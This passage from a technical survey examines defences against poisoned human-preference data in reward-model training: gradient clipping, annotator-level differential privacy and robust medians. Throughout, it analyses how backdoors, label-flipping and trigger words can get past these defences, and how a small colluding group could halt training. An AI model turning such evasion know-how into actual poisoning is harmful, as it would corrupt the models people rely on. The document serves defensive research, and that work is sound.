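where Φ is a convex function that depends on the answer scale. The first term expresses a prior belief that scores lie near zero with variance σ², and it acts as a penalty on large scores.

Suppose no answer can be stronger than r_max. Changing one comparison affects the slope of this loss only at the two items involved, by at most 2r_max each, which makes a vector of length at most 2√2 · r_max. The penalty makes the slope rise by at least 1/σ² per unit of distance. Fageot and colleagues conclude that the whole list of scores moves by at most

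4√2 · r_max · σ²

and the same limit holds for adding or removing a comparison. (A slightly sharper version of the last step would halve the constant.) Without the penalty, the bound becomes infinite. It also fails on an unbounded scale. In the Gaussian version of the model, for example, the scores depend linearly on the answers, so an answer 100 times as strong has 100 times the effect.

The guarantee limits the effect of a single comparison, so the bound for an annotator grows in proportion to the number of comparisons they make. For example, with r_max = 1 and σ² = 0.01, one comparison can move the scores by at most 0.057. An annotator with 67 comparisons can move them by at most 3.8, and one with 640 by at most 36. The bound doesn't shrink as other people contribute more, because this loss sums the comparisons instead of averaging them.

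That is less of a problem on Tournesol, a platform that uses the model on volunteers' comparisons of videos. Tournesol fits the model to each contributor's comparisons separately, so the bound mainly protects people from their own misclicks. A voting rule with its own resilience guarantee then combines the results. The penalty does not necessarily reduce accuracy either, since Fageot and colleagues found in a simulation with 500 items that a weak penalty gave slightly smaller errors than none.

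### Neural reward models

A neural network's loss is not convex, so the argument for the final weights fails. If the slope of the loss changes by at most β per unit of distance, the recursion of Hardt and colleagues allows ρ to be as large as 1 + ηβ, so each step may widen the gap a little. With 100 annotators, C = 1, η = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, the final weights under a convex loss can differ by at most 0.13 with a penalty of λ = 0.1, and by at most 0.2 without one. Without convexity, and with β = 1, the bound is about 420, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

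Real networks are only sometimes this sensitive. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of identical networks on the same data in the same order, after slightly changing one copy's weights. In an image classifier trained from scratch, changing a single weight at the start led the two copies to different solutions. Similar changes made 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect.

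Reward models usually start from a pretrained language model, and the pretrained networks in these experiments withstood far larger changes, but some language models became less stable in later training after longer pretraining. The distance between two copies did not grow exponentially, so 420 is probably much too pessimistic a forecast. Distance may be the wrong thing to limit, because in the fine-tuned language models it had little or no relation to whether the two copies had settled in the same valley. A developer who wants to know how much one annotator changed a neural reward model would do better to compare the scores it gives with and without that annotator's data. Kwok and colleagues did not test reward models, and they altered weights rather than training data.

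The limit on a single step holds only for plain gradient steps. Most large models are trained with optimisers such as Adam, which divides each weight's average gradient by an estimate of that gradient's usual size. If clipping makes all the gradients ten times smaller, Adam's steps stay about as long as before. If only one annotator's comparisons affect a weight, then with n = 100 and C = 1, a plain step moves that weight by at most η/100, but Adam moves it by about η. With Adam, clipping therefore does almost nothing to limit the influence of an annotator who is the only one to label a topic.

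Clipping still limits one annotator's influence relative to the others wherever their comparisons affect the same weights. To restore the absolute limit, a developer can compute a separate update for each annotator, clip the updates after any rescaling, and apply their average without rescaling it again. Federated systems that clip each client's update do roughly this. For a large reward model, computing hundreds of separate updates per step would take a lot of compute.

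### Clipping as a defence against poisoning

The mathematics limits the worst case, but a defence could work better or worse against real attacks than this limit implies. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) tested clipping without noise on classifiers of images and shopping records, because poisoned examples tended to produce longer gradients than clean ones.

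Some of the attacks tried to make the model misclassify a chosen target. When the attacker could add only one example to the shopping data, clipping cut the success rate from 47% to 9%. On a set of colour photographs, the rate fell from 50% to 21%, but the model also lost almost half its accuracy. When the attacker could add several examples, the attack on the shopping data still succeeded more than 94% of the time at every threshold, though the average number of examples it needed rose from 1.08 to 5.43. Hong and colleagues clipped each example separately, so an attacker could get round the limit by adding more examples. If those five or six examples came from the same account, clipping per annotator would have put them all under a single limit.

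Clipping also had mixed results against attacks on overall accuracy. Adding examples with randomly flipped labels, equal to 40% of the clean data, lowered accuracy by 2.8% without clipping and 1.1% with it. Against a stronger attack that used thousands of copies of the same few images, a tight clipping threshold increased the accuracy loss from 17.8% to 21.7%. Hong and colleagues call that attack unrealistic because the copies look nothing like normal data, but annotators can easily submit repeated votes on one invented fact.

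Federated learning comes closer to annotator-level limits, since the server clips everything a client sends in a round. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with one attacker among the 30 clients in each round. The attacker tried to make the model classify certain people's sevens as ones. Clipping updates to a maximum length of 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on other digits, but a limit of 5 did not stop it. In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates were shorter than 2, so the limit of 3 changed few of them.

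Clipping was less effective in later tests on text. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), clipping alone reduced a backdoor's success rate from 90% to 26% on images. On Reddit comments, however, three backdoors still worked about 60–70% of the time after clipping, and one in a dataset of tweets worked 43% of the time.

These results probably overstate how much clipping would help a reward model. A hostile client can send any update, and the attacker in the digit experiment multiplied its update by 30 to overwhelm the other 29 clients. Clipping removes most of that advantage. An annotator sends only labels, and the developer computes the gradient. In a linear reward model, a false label can't produce a longer gradient than an honest but surprising label on the same comparison. Clipping would therefore mostly prevent an attack that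 annotators can't carry out, except perhaps those who write unusual prompts for a neural model.

Label flipping has proved harder to stop. In *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) trained a digit classifier with ten honest participants, who held very different data, and three hostile ones. They clipped each gradient to a fixed maximum length of 2, then combined the gradients with a rule that resists outliers. Clipping helped when the attackers reversed the sign of their gradients, but failed completely when they flipped labels instead.

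They also proved that any fixed threshold breaks the usual guarantee for such combination rules. The guarantee requires the result to stay close to the honest participants' average, and closer the more they agree. If they all send the same gradient of length 10, the result must have length 10, but a threshold of 2 shortens it to 2. Their alternative sets the threshold from the gradients themselves. If up to f of the n participants may be attackers, it shortens the k longest gradients to the length of the next longest, where k is 2(f/n)(n − f) rounded down. This keeps the guarantee, with a somewhat weaker constant. It improved accuracy most when participants' data differed widely.

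With eleven annotators and one possible attacker, k is 1. The rule cuts the report of 10 to 0.4, the size of the next largest, and the mean falls to 0.04, compared with 0.09 under the fixed range. But the threshold depends on what the other annotators submit, so a developer can't state a maximum influence in advance. If several honest reports were very large, the attacker's report could still be very large after the cut.

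More recent work treats clipping as one part of a larger defence. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) compares methods including centred clipping, which limits how far each update may lie from a reference point. In one setting, accuracy with centred clipping fell from 74% when 20% of clients were malicious to 10% when 30% were, no better than guessing among ten classes. A trimmed mean, which discards extreme values, still reached 88%. Limiting each client's update evidently gives little protection when nearly a third of clients work together.

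*Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) clips the update after the server has filtered and combined the clients' updates, because attackers may be the majority in a particular round. The server also does some training itself, partly to make up for the progress honest clients lose under a tight threshold. Clipping the combined update limits how far the model moves in a round, but it doesn't limit each participant's share of that movement. If the honest updates nearly cancel, a single hostile update could still determine the direction.

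Nobody seems to have published a test of clipping on its own in federated preference learning, the setting closest to a reward model with a limit on each annotator. *APPA* (2026) addresses fairness instead. It trains one language model on the preferences of several groups, giving more weight to groups that the model has served badly so far, and it improved results for the worst-served group by up to 28% over plain averaging. A developer who combined such a method with clipping would have to clip last or include the largest possible weight in the bound, because reweighting after clipping could multiply an annotator's contribution beyond the limit C.

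## Differential privacy for whole annotators

Clipping limits how far one annotator can move a reward model, but comparing models trained with and without that annotator's data could still reveal a difference. Differential privacy hides this difference by adding random noise, so that either dataset could plausibly have produced the resulting model. Its inventors wanted to protect people's data, but it also gives some protection against poisoning, because an annotator whose data barely affect which models are likely can't steer training far. The protection depends on the amount of noise and on whether the guarantee covers one label or everything an annotator contributes.

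### One label or one annotator

Let A be a training procedure that uses random numbers, so that the same data can lead to different models. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every set S of possible models and every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The number δ, often 10^(−5), allows for rare cases in which the factor e^ε doesn't hold.

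Suppose a model trained without some annotator's data has a 1% chance of recommending a certain share. At ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so adding that annotator's data can raise the chance to at most 2.7% (ignoring δ). At ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the definition would allow a chance of 0.03% to rise to about 89%.

What the guarantee protects depends on which datasets count as neighbouring. Two datasets are neighbours at label level if they differ in a single label, and at annotator level if they differ in any or all of one annotator's labels. A label-level guarantee of ε implies an annotator-level guarantee of mε for an annotator with m labels, because changing the labels one at a time allows another factor of e^ε with each change. The median annotator in the five-country dataset made 67 comparisons, so a label-level ε of 1 amounts to an annotator-level ε of 67 for that person, which is no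 protection in practice.

The annotator-level guarantee of Zhang, Lei and colleagues treats the prompts and responses as public. This is called label differential privacy, and it suits annotators who only choose between responses that a company shows them.

### Noise on the average flattery weight

To see how the noise works, suppose we again clip the eleven annotators' reported weights to the range from −1 to 1. Replacing one report then changes the mean by at most 2/11, or about 0.18. This maximum change, which privacy researchers call the sensitivity, is the influence limit Δ for a single number.

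The developer then adds a random number from a Laplace distribution, whose density at t is proportional to e^(−|t|/b). Shifting this distribution by Δ changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b). Choosing b = Δ/ε therefore makes the published mean ε-differentially private, with δ = 0.

The noise has an average size of b, which is 0.18 at ε = 1 and 0.023 at ε = 8. With clipping alone, the mean was 0.09. At ε = 1 the noise averages twice that, nearly as large as the honest annotators' weights, which have an average size of 0.2. At ε = 8 the noise averages only a quarter of the eleventh annotator's effect, so anyone who knew the other ten reports could make a good guess at the eleventh. More annotators would greatly reduce the noise. With 1,100 of them, it would average 0.0018 at ε = 1.

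The noise averages to zero, so it doesn't reduce the eleventh annotator's expected effect, which stays at 0.09 for every ε. Clipping limits that effect, and the noise makes it hard to detect. A developer who worries about poisoning but not privacy therefore has much less reason to add the noise.

### Flipping labels before anyone sees them

The developer had to see everyone's true report to compute that mean. This is central privacy, in which annotators trust the developer with their data and the noise protects them from everyone else. Under local privacy, each annotator's device adds noise to the labels before sending them, so the developer never sees the true labels.

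The usual local method for one-bit labels is randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys with embarrassing questions. The annotator's software sends the true label with probability σ(ε) = e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite label otherwise. The first probability is e^ε times the second, as the definition requires. At ε = 1, the software sends the true label 73% of the time.

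The company knows how often the software flips labels, so it can correct for the flips on average. If we write the two possible labels as +1 and −1, the average noisy label is the true one times 2σ(ε) − 1. Multiplying by

c(ε) = 1/(2σ(ε) − 1) = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1)

restores the right average, but it also magnifies the random errors. In the analysis of *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025), n noisy labels are worth only n/c(ε)² clean ones.

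To protect an annotator with m labels, randomised response has to divide the privacy budget ε among them, giving each label ε/m. At ε = 8 and m = 50, each label gets 0.16, and the software keeps the true label with a probability of only 0.54. With 640 labels, that probability would fall to 0.503, close to random.

In one of their experiments, Zhang, Lei and colleagues had 1,800 annotators with 50 labels each. By the formula above, these 90,000 labels would be equivalent to about 570 clean ones at ε = 8. If each annotator had given a single label and used the whole privacy budget on it, the total would have been equivalent to almost 1,800 clean labels, so the other 49 labels per annotator make the result worse. Four labels per annotator would be best, equivalent to about 4,200 clean labels.

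### Noise on each annotator's gradient

A company that sees the true labels can add noise once per annotator instead of once per label. DP-SGD, the standard way to train a neural network privately, clips the gradient from each training example, averages the results and adds Gaussian noise at every step. Privacy accounting software calculates how much noise the whole run needs.

Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, compared two ways of extending this protection from single examples to people. One of them, group privacy, keeps at most k examples from each person and runs ordinary DP-SGD with enough extra noise to cover k changes. The other averages each person's gradients first and clips the average, as in the last section, before adding noise. With n annotators in a batch, the noisy gradient is

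g̃ = (1/n) · [Σ_i clip(g_i) + N(0, σ²C²I)]

where C is the clipping threshold and σ here stands for the noise level that the accounting software chooses. Chua and colleagues call this user-wise DP-SGD; for preference data it is annotator-wise DP-SGD.

In one experiment, GPT-2, a small language model, was trained on emails from the energy company Enron, with each sender treated as one person. The median sender had written two of the emails and the busiest 5,049, so a guarantee per email would have protected senders very unequally. At ε = 8, annotator-wise DP-SGD reached a perplexity of 28.3 and group privacy reached 28.5. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. On a second dataset, of book summaries, the two methods performed almost equally well.

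Adding privacy raised perplexity on the emails far more than the choice between the methods did, from a baseline of about 18.6 without privacy. Group privacy also required a compromise on k, because keeping more emails per person adds useful variety but needs more noise. At ε = 1, keeping five worked better than keeping two or ten.

### How AUP-RLHF adds less noise

DP-SGD scales its noise to the clipping threshold C, the largest gradient that anyone could submit. If nearly all annotators' mean gradients lie close together, that is more noise than necessary. AUP-RLHF, the method of Zhang, Lei and colleagues, scales the noise to the distance between annotators instead. It adapts an earlier algorithm by Hilal Asi and Daogao Liu to reward models, and each training step works as follows:

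1. Draw a random batch of annotators and compute each one's mean gradient.
2. Count how many pairs of annotators have mean gradients within a distance τ of each other, and add noise to the count. If the result is too low, stop training.
3. For each annotator, count how many in the batch lie within 2τ. Drop annotators with fewer than half the batch nearby and keep those with at least two thirds. In between, keep each one with a probability that rises steadily from 0 to 1.
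4. Average the gradients that remain, add Gaussian noise in proportion to τ, and update the weights.

The gradual rule in step 3 matters for privacy because, with a sharp cut-off, one annotator's data could determine whether several others were included, and so change the average greatly.

In the earlier example with eleven annotators, the ten honest annotators' mean gradients lie between −0.1 and 0.1 and the eleventh's has size 0.5, assuming one-bit labels, a current flattery weight of zero and enough labels for chance to play no part. If τ is 0.2, all ten honest annotators are within τ of one another. Step 2 counts ordered pairs, including each annotator paired with themselves, and divides by the batch size, which gives 101/11, or 9.2. The threshold is four fifths of the batch, or 8.8, so the batch passes, though with so few people the noise could easily reverse that. The eleventh annotator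 is just over 0.4 from the nearest honest one, so nobody else is within 2τ of them. Step 3 removes them and keeps everyone else, but it would also remove an honest annotator with equally unusual tastes.

The test in step 2 also gives attackers a way to stop training. In a batch of 50, six annotators who agree with each other but not with the rest lower the score to 39.4, below the threshold of 40. About 11% of a batch can therefore halt the algorithm, whether those annotators are attackers or an honest minority.

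#### The error bounds

Let n be the number of annotators, m the number of labels from each and d the number of features. Zhang, Lei and colleagues bound the distance between the fitted weights and the true ones, assuming a linear reward model and data that cover every direction in feature space. They also prove a lower bound that no annotator-level private method can beat in the worst case. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

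| | Error in the weights | Effect of four times as many labels per annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised response, when ε/m is small | (d/ε) · √(m/n) | Error doubles |
| AUP-RLHF | d/√(mn) + d√d/(√m · nε) | Error halves |
| Lower bound for any method | d/√(mn) + √d/(√m · nε) | Error halves |

When privacy noise dominates, AUP-RLHF's bound is smaller than randomised response's by a factor of m√n/√d. For example, with 1,800 annotators, 50 labels each and 768 features, the factor is about 77. The privacy term in AUP-RLHF's bound is still d times as large as in the lower bound, so a better method or a better proof may exist.

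The improvement with m depends on the theory's strong assumption that all annotators share one set of true weights and differ only by chance. Under that assumption, their mean gradients get closer together as each annotator supplies more labels, so τ can shrink in proportion to 1/√m. But if two annotators really disagree about flattery, more labels only make the estimate of their disagreement more precise. In the example, the honest annotators at the two extremes stay 0.2 apart however many labels they provide.

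Chua and colleagues had already found a problem of this kind with Asi and Liu's algorithm. For most settings, it needed less noise than annotator-wise DP-SGD only if τ was below a tenth of C, but τ and C were about equal in their data. The emails and book summaries they used probably differ more from person to person than preference labels do, so the result may not carry over to reward models. A developer should still measure how close the gradients are before relying on the smaller noise.

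#### The measured results

Zhang, Lei and colleagues used a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries to calculate how much noise each method would add. They held the total number of labels fixed, so more labels per annotator meant fewer annotators.

| Privacy budget ε | Labels per annotator | Noise in AUP-RLHF | Noise in annotator-wise DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.366 | 1.101 |
| 1 | 50 | 2.429 | 2.402 |
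| 3 | 5 | 0.139 | 0.726 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.461 | 1.182 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.086 | 0.531 |
| 8 | 50 | 0.189 | 0.750 |

At m = 50, where each annotator contributes most, AUP-RLHF needs about a quarter of the noise at ε = 8 but has no advantage at ε = 1, where privacy is strongest.

The researchers then trained reward models on 50 labels from each of 1,800 annotators and used them to train language models. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with those the models wrote before this training. At ε = 3, every private method won less than half of the comparisons, so training on the private preferences had made the summaries worse. At ε = 8, AUP-RLHF did better than the other private methods, and its win rate on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, rose from 39% to 63%. It also led in a second task, writing positive film reviews, with 2,500 annotators and ten labels each.

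AUP-RLHF was the best of the methods the researchers tested, but it gave a useful result only at ε = 8. The algorithm's privacy proof covers values of ε below 1, and for the experiments they used accounting software to set the noise.

### From privacy to a bound on poisoning

What does an ε of 8 promise against an attacker? Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, gave a general answer. Describe the attacker's aim by a cost that is never negative and is zero when the model is exactly what the attacker wants. It could be half the squared distance between the learned weights and a target. Let J(D) be the average cost over the random noise in training. If an attacker changes the data of k contributors and so turns D into D̃, then under ε-differential privacy

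J(D̃) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(D)

The proof changes one contributor at a time. Under differential privacy, each change shrinks the probability that the cost exceeds any given level by a factor of at most e^ε. The average cost is the integral of these probabilities over all levels, so it also shrinks by at most e^ε. Repeating this for k contributors gives the theorem. An attacker therefore needs at least log(t)/ε contributors to divide the average cost by t.

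Ma and colleagues state the result for single data items, but it applies to any unit that the privacy guarantee covers. With annotator-level privacy at ε = 0.1, ten colluding annotators could reduce the attacker's loss by at most 63%. At ε = 1, the same limit applies to one annotator. At ε = 8, one annotator could reduce the loss to as little as 1/2,981 of its value on clean data, which would be almost complete success for the attacker.

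Allowing a positive δ weakens the bound further. Ma and colleagues' result then requires the cost to have a maximum, and the guaranteed minimum cost can fall to zero. With ε = 8 and δ = 10^(−5), it reaches zero once three annotators work together.

An annotator's actual influence can be much smaller than a weak differential privacy guarantee allows. Suppose the eleventh annotator wants the flattery weight to be 1, and their loss is half the squared distance between the learned weight and that target. With Laplace noise at ε = 8, their average loss is 0.50 if they honestly report 0 and 0.41 if they report 10, which the developer clips to 1. Misreporting therefore reduces their loss by 17%, while the theorem allows a reduction of up to 99.97%. Clipping the reports gives a much tighter limit than the value of ε does. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, attacks also did less damage than the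 theorem permits. At large values of ε, a developer should therefore report the sensitivity as the limit on influence and ε as the privacy guarantee.

### Annotators who skip the noise

In central methods, the company adds the noise, so it applies to every annotator. Randomised response relies on software on the annotator's side, and an annotator who alters it can send any label they like. When the company then corrects for the noise it expects, it increases that label's influence.

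At ε/m = 0.16, the correction factor c is about 12.5. An honest annotator's noisy labels mostly cancel out, and multiplying by 12.5 restores their average strength to 1. If an annotator sends +1 every time, the labels don't cancel, so each enters training with a strength of 12.5. In the experiment with 1,800 annotators, 50 such labels would have as much influence as 626 honest ones, or 0.7% of the dataset's 90,000 labels, while the annotator's fair share is under 0.06%. Even an annotator who reports their true preferences would gain influence by switching the noise off.

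Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, analysed both possible orders of events. An attacker changes a share α of the n labels, either before randomised response or after it. For linear models and data that cover every direction, and leaving out constants, the error in the weights is at most about

α + c(ε)/√n if the attacker acts before the noise

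c(ε) · α + c(ε)/√n if the attacker acts after the noise

Here ε is the budget for one label, so an annotator-level guarantee would use ε/m. In the first case, the attacker's term doesn't depend on ε, because randomised response treats a lie like any other label and the correction restores it to full strength on average. In the second case, stronger privacy makes the attack more powerful.

These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the damage always grows by the full factor c. Zhou and colleagues think it does when the data cover every direction, but suspect that √c is the right factor for a weaker bound that doesn't need this assumption. They also report a difference between the two orders in experiments with the language model GPT2-large.

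A company could prevent the problem by flipping the labels itself, but it would then see the true labels. In that case it might as well use a central method, which needs far less noise for annotators who provide many labels. Local privacy suits annotators who don't trust the company, provided the company can trust the software those annotators run.

### Annotators who write the prompts

Label differential privacy compares datasets that have the same prompts and responses and differ only in their labels, so it doesn't limit the influence an annotator can have by writing prompts. Randomised response, for example, flips some labels but leaves the text unchanged. A secret trigger word like the one Rando and Tramèr planted would therefore reach the training data intact.

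Methods that add noise to gradients can also protect prompts, because an annotator's whole contribution reaches the model through the gradient. The developer has to state the guarantee for the full comparison and set the clipping threshold accordingly. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) does this for single comparisons, mainly to protect the user who typed the prompt. In its example, a 35-year-old software engineer asks a chatbot about treatment for early-onset Parkinson's disease and mentions enough personal details to be identified, so hiding only which answer they preferred would protect very little.

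Cho and Sun add noise only while training the reward model. Under differential privacy's post-processing property, later calculations can't weaken the guarantee unless they use the private data again, so the reward model can guide a language model with no further privacy loss. In their method, a public language model writes N responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Earlier methods also added noise when training the language model, so they had to split either the data or the privacy budget between the two stages.

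Reward models are also easier to train privately. Cho and Sun keep the network fixed and train only the linear layer on top. That layer's gradients have a built-in maximum length, so clipping them at that length never changes them, whereas clipping distorts a language model's gradients.

With n comparisons and d features, they show that the loss in the quality of responses, compared with using the true reward, is at most of the order

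ηd/n + ηd/(n²ε²)

where η sets how far the final policy may move from the original model. The first term is the ordinary cost of learning from limited data and the second is the cost of privacy. The second becomes the smaller one once n exceeds 1/ε², which is only four comparisons at ε = 0.5. The formula hides constants that can be large when there are many features, so the real crossover comes later, but the privacy cost does fall faster than the ordinary error as data accumulate. Cho and Sun also prove that no private method can do much better, provided n is larger than about d/ε.

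Cho and Sun trained on 32,000 comparisons from Anthropic's early dataset, using the features of Gemma-2B. The private reward model agreed with the human choice in 58.9% of test comparisons at ε = 0.5 and 59.7% at ε = 2. Two methods that added noise to the language model reached between 52% and 53%. The comparison is not quite fair, because those methods produce no separate scores, so they had to be judged by which response the language model gave a higher probability. The small gain from a larger ε suggests that the fixed features limited accuracy more than the noise did.

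On artificial data with known rewards, where all the methods could be scored on the same measure, the results depended on η. With 1,000 comparisons, ε = 1 and a policy that had to stay close to the original, Cho and Sun's method lost 0.024 in quality. Private DPO, which adds noise to DPO, lost 0.270, which was worse than leaving the original policy unchanged. Private DPO did better than Cho and Sun's method when the policy could move further and there were only 100 comparisons.

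Picking among a public model's responses is also limited by the number of candidates, regardless of privacy. When a test prompt asked for a chief executive's phone number, the method chose an invented number with two or four candidates and a refusal only with eight or more.

The guarantee covers only one comparison, which is its main weakness for limiting an annotator's influence. If one crowdworker supplied 4% of the 32,000 training pairs, or 1,280 comparisons, adding up an ε of 0.5 for each would give a total of 640 for that person. More careful accounting would lower the figure, but hardly to a useful level. However, the second stage works with any private reward model, so a developer could train the linear layer with annotator-wise DP-SGD to cover each person's prompts and labels together. The developer would also have to keep the annotators' prompts out of any later training, because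 the post-processing rule would not apply if they were reused.

### Privacy without added noise

Language models already choose their words at random, and Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF*, argue that this randomness provides some privacy for free. KL regularisation is the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point π_0 during reinforcement learning. The policy that best balances reward against this penalty gives response y to prompt x a probability proportional to

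π_0(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/η)

where a larger η now means a stronger penalty. (Cho and Sun use η the other way round.) This has nearly the same form as the exponential mechanism, a standard tool in differential privacy that picks an option at random and favours those with higher scores. If one label can change any score by at most Δ, a single response from this policy is label-private with ε = 2Δ/η.

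For a linear reward model, the paper shows that Δ is at most (1 + e^(2B))/s, where B is the largest allowed length of the weight vector and s measures how much data there is in the least-covered direction of feature space. If B = 1, η = 0.1 and s = 100, one response has an ε of about 1.7. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons with 1,000 features could reach s = 100 if the comparisons were well spread across feature space.

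This guarantee is much narrower than the others. It covers one label and one response, and simple addition of the privacy budgets gives an ε of about 1,700 for a thousand responses. It doesn't cover the release of the reward model or the policy itself. It also assumes that training finds the ideal policy or comes very close. Zhang, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this is a weaker form of privacy, which they accept in order to leave the training algorithm unchanged.

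The bound on Δ is the more relevant part for poisoning because it limits a single label's influence. With the same numbers, one label can move a score by at most 0.08. For an annotator with 67 labels, the limit is 5.6, which rules out nothing because the analysis already assumes that all scores lie between −1 and 1.

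## Medians and other robust ways to combine annotators

Clipping limits each annotator's influence on one shared reward model. A developer can instead fit a separate model to each annotator's comparisons and then combine the results. Annotator n has a personal score θ_n for each response, or a personal vector of weights, and a rule combines all the annotators' scores or vectors into one for everybody. Statisticians call the rule robust if a few extreme values can't change the result much. Taking the mean, for example of the eleven weights on flattery, is the simplest rule, but it isn't robust.

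### How many liars a rule can withstand

The usual measure of robustness is the breakdown point, the smallest share of the inputs that someone has to control to move the result as far as they like. For the mean of n reports it is 1/n, because a single annotator is enough. A trimmed mean drops the k highest and k lowest reports and averages the rest, so breaking it takes k + 1 colluding annotators. No minority of annotators can move the median, the middle report, as far as they like.

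| Rule | Weight on flattery when the eleventh annotator reports 10 | Weight when they report 100 | Annotators out of 11 needed to move it without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.91 | 9.09 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean, one dropped at each end | 0.04 | 0.04 | 2 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | 6 |

If more liars join the ten honest annotators and also report 10, the median rises slowly at first. With nine liars it is 0.4, which is still a weight that one honest annotator reported. With ten liars it is 5.2, halfway between 0.4 and 10.

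Most reward models have many weights, so using a median requires extending it to vectors, which is commonly done in two ways. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each weight separately. The geometric median is the point z that minimizes Σ ‖z − θ_n‖, the total distance to the annotators' weight vectors θ_n. The two are the same in one dimension but can differ a lot in several. Suppose there are three traits and three annotators, each of whom gives a weight of 1 to a different trait and 0 to the other two. Two of the three weights for each trait are 0, so the coordinate-wise median is 0 for every trait and the reward model has no preferences. The geometric median gives each trait a weight of one third.

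*On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) describes the geometric median as a tug-of-war in which every voter pulls the result towards their own vector with the same force, however far away that vector is. A minority of annotators therefore cannot move the result arbitrarily far, although an annotator can sometimes still gain by misreporting.

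One half is the highest possible breakdown point for any rule whose result shifts by the same amount as the reports when they all shift equally. But *Quadratically Regularized Medians in Metric and Wasserstein Spaces* (Bonnet-Weill, Tacchi-Bénard and Zaupa, 2026) points out that the breakdown point only shows whether attackers can move the result without limit. A minority that can't do so may still move it a long way.

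### When only one annotator has judged an item

The breakdown point is also a share of the people who judged a particular item, and there may be very few of them. If only the eleventh annotator scored a response, the median is that annotator's score of 10. The ten honest annotators give no protection because they didn't score it.

A developer could enter a 0 for everyone who hasn't judged the item. The median would be 0 in this case, but it would also be 0 if four honest experts had judged the item and agreed on a score of 2. No item could get a score other than 0 until half of all annotators had judged it, which in a large dataset would leave almost every item at 0.

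A single annotator can change a median substantially even when many people have judged an item. Suppose 1,000 annotators score a response at 0 and 1,000 score it at 5. Any number from 0 to 5 is then a median, and a common convention is to use the one closest to zero. If one more annotator scores the response at 5, the median moves from 0 to 5.

In *Robust Sparse Voting*, Allouah and colleagues use this kind of split to prove that the median lacks Lipschitz resilience, which requires that discarding one voter change each score by at most a chosen number L. For any L, they place half the voters at 0 and half at 2L. One extra voter can then move the median by 2L, no matter how many voters there are. The mean's breakdown point of 1/n implies that it lacks the property too.

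### A median with a limit per annotator

To get a rule that does have this property, Allouah and colleagues add a penalty to the quantity that the median minimises. Their quadratically regularised median is the z that minimises

z²/(2L) + Σ_n |z − θ_n|

where the sum covers only the annotators who scored the item. The penalty pulls z towards 0, and its slope, z/L, grows steadily with distance. Each annotator contributes a slope of +1 or −1, depending on which side of z their score lies. Discarding one annotator therefore changes the total slope by at most 1. Since the penalty makes the slope rise by 1/L per unit of distance, z moves by at most L.

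The slopes also make the rule easy to calculate by hand. Unless z lands exactly on somebody's score, it equals L times the difference between the number of annotators above it and the number below. With L = 0.1, an item judged by only one annotator gets a score of 0.1 whether they report 10 or a million. Ten annotators who all report 10 bring the score to 1, and a hundred bring it to 10, where it stays if more people agree with them. In the example with eleven annotators, the result is 0, as with the ordinary median. In the example with 2,000 annotators split between 0 and 5, the extra vote moves the score from 0 to 0.1 instead of to 5.

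The limit applies equally to honest annotators. If only three experts judge a topic, they can raise a response's score to at most 0.3. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that response would beat one with a score of 0 in at most 57% of comparisons, however strongly the experts prefer it. Bonnet-Weill and colleagues describe the drawback as losing exactness, which means returning any value that all annotators agree on, and equivariance, which means that the result shifts along with the reports. No rule that limits each annotator's influence can be exact, because an exact rule would always adopt a lone annotator's report as the score, however extreme it was.

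#### Getting the mean back

The median depends on how many people lie on each side of it, not on how strongly they feel. Allouah and colleagues therefore also built a Lipschitz-robustified mean. It computes the quadratically regularised median with L/4 in place of L, clips every report to within L · n/4 of that median, where n is the number of people who reported, and averages the results.

With eleven annotators and L = 0.1, the centre is 0 and reports may lie up to 0.275 away from it. The rule therefore clips the eleventh report from 10 to 0.275, and the mean is 0.025. With 400 annotators the permitted distance would be 10, so the rule would not clip the same report, but as one of 400 it would again add 0.025 to the mean. A fixed clipping range has to be chosen in advance to suit the data, whereas this range widens as annotators join, until it no longer clips any honest report. For example,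 if all reports lie between −0.4 and 0.4, the rule returns their exact mean once there are 32 annotators.

### Annotators who use different scales

One person's 8 out of 10 may be another's 6, so combining scores only makes sense on a common scale. Rescaling each person's scores to run from 0 to 1 doesn't provide one when people score different items. Allouah and colleagues give an example in which voters agree about four items, with true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2, but use two different scales. Half the voters score only the first three items, as −3, −2 and 0, and the other half score only the last three, as 0, 4 and 6.

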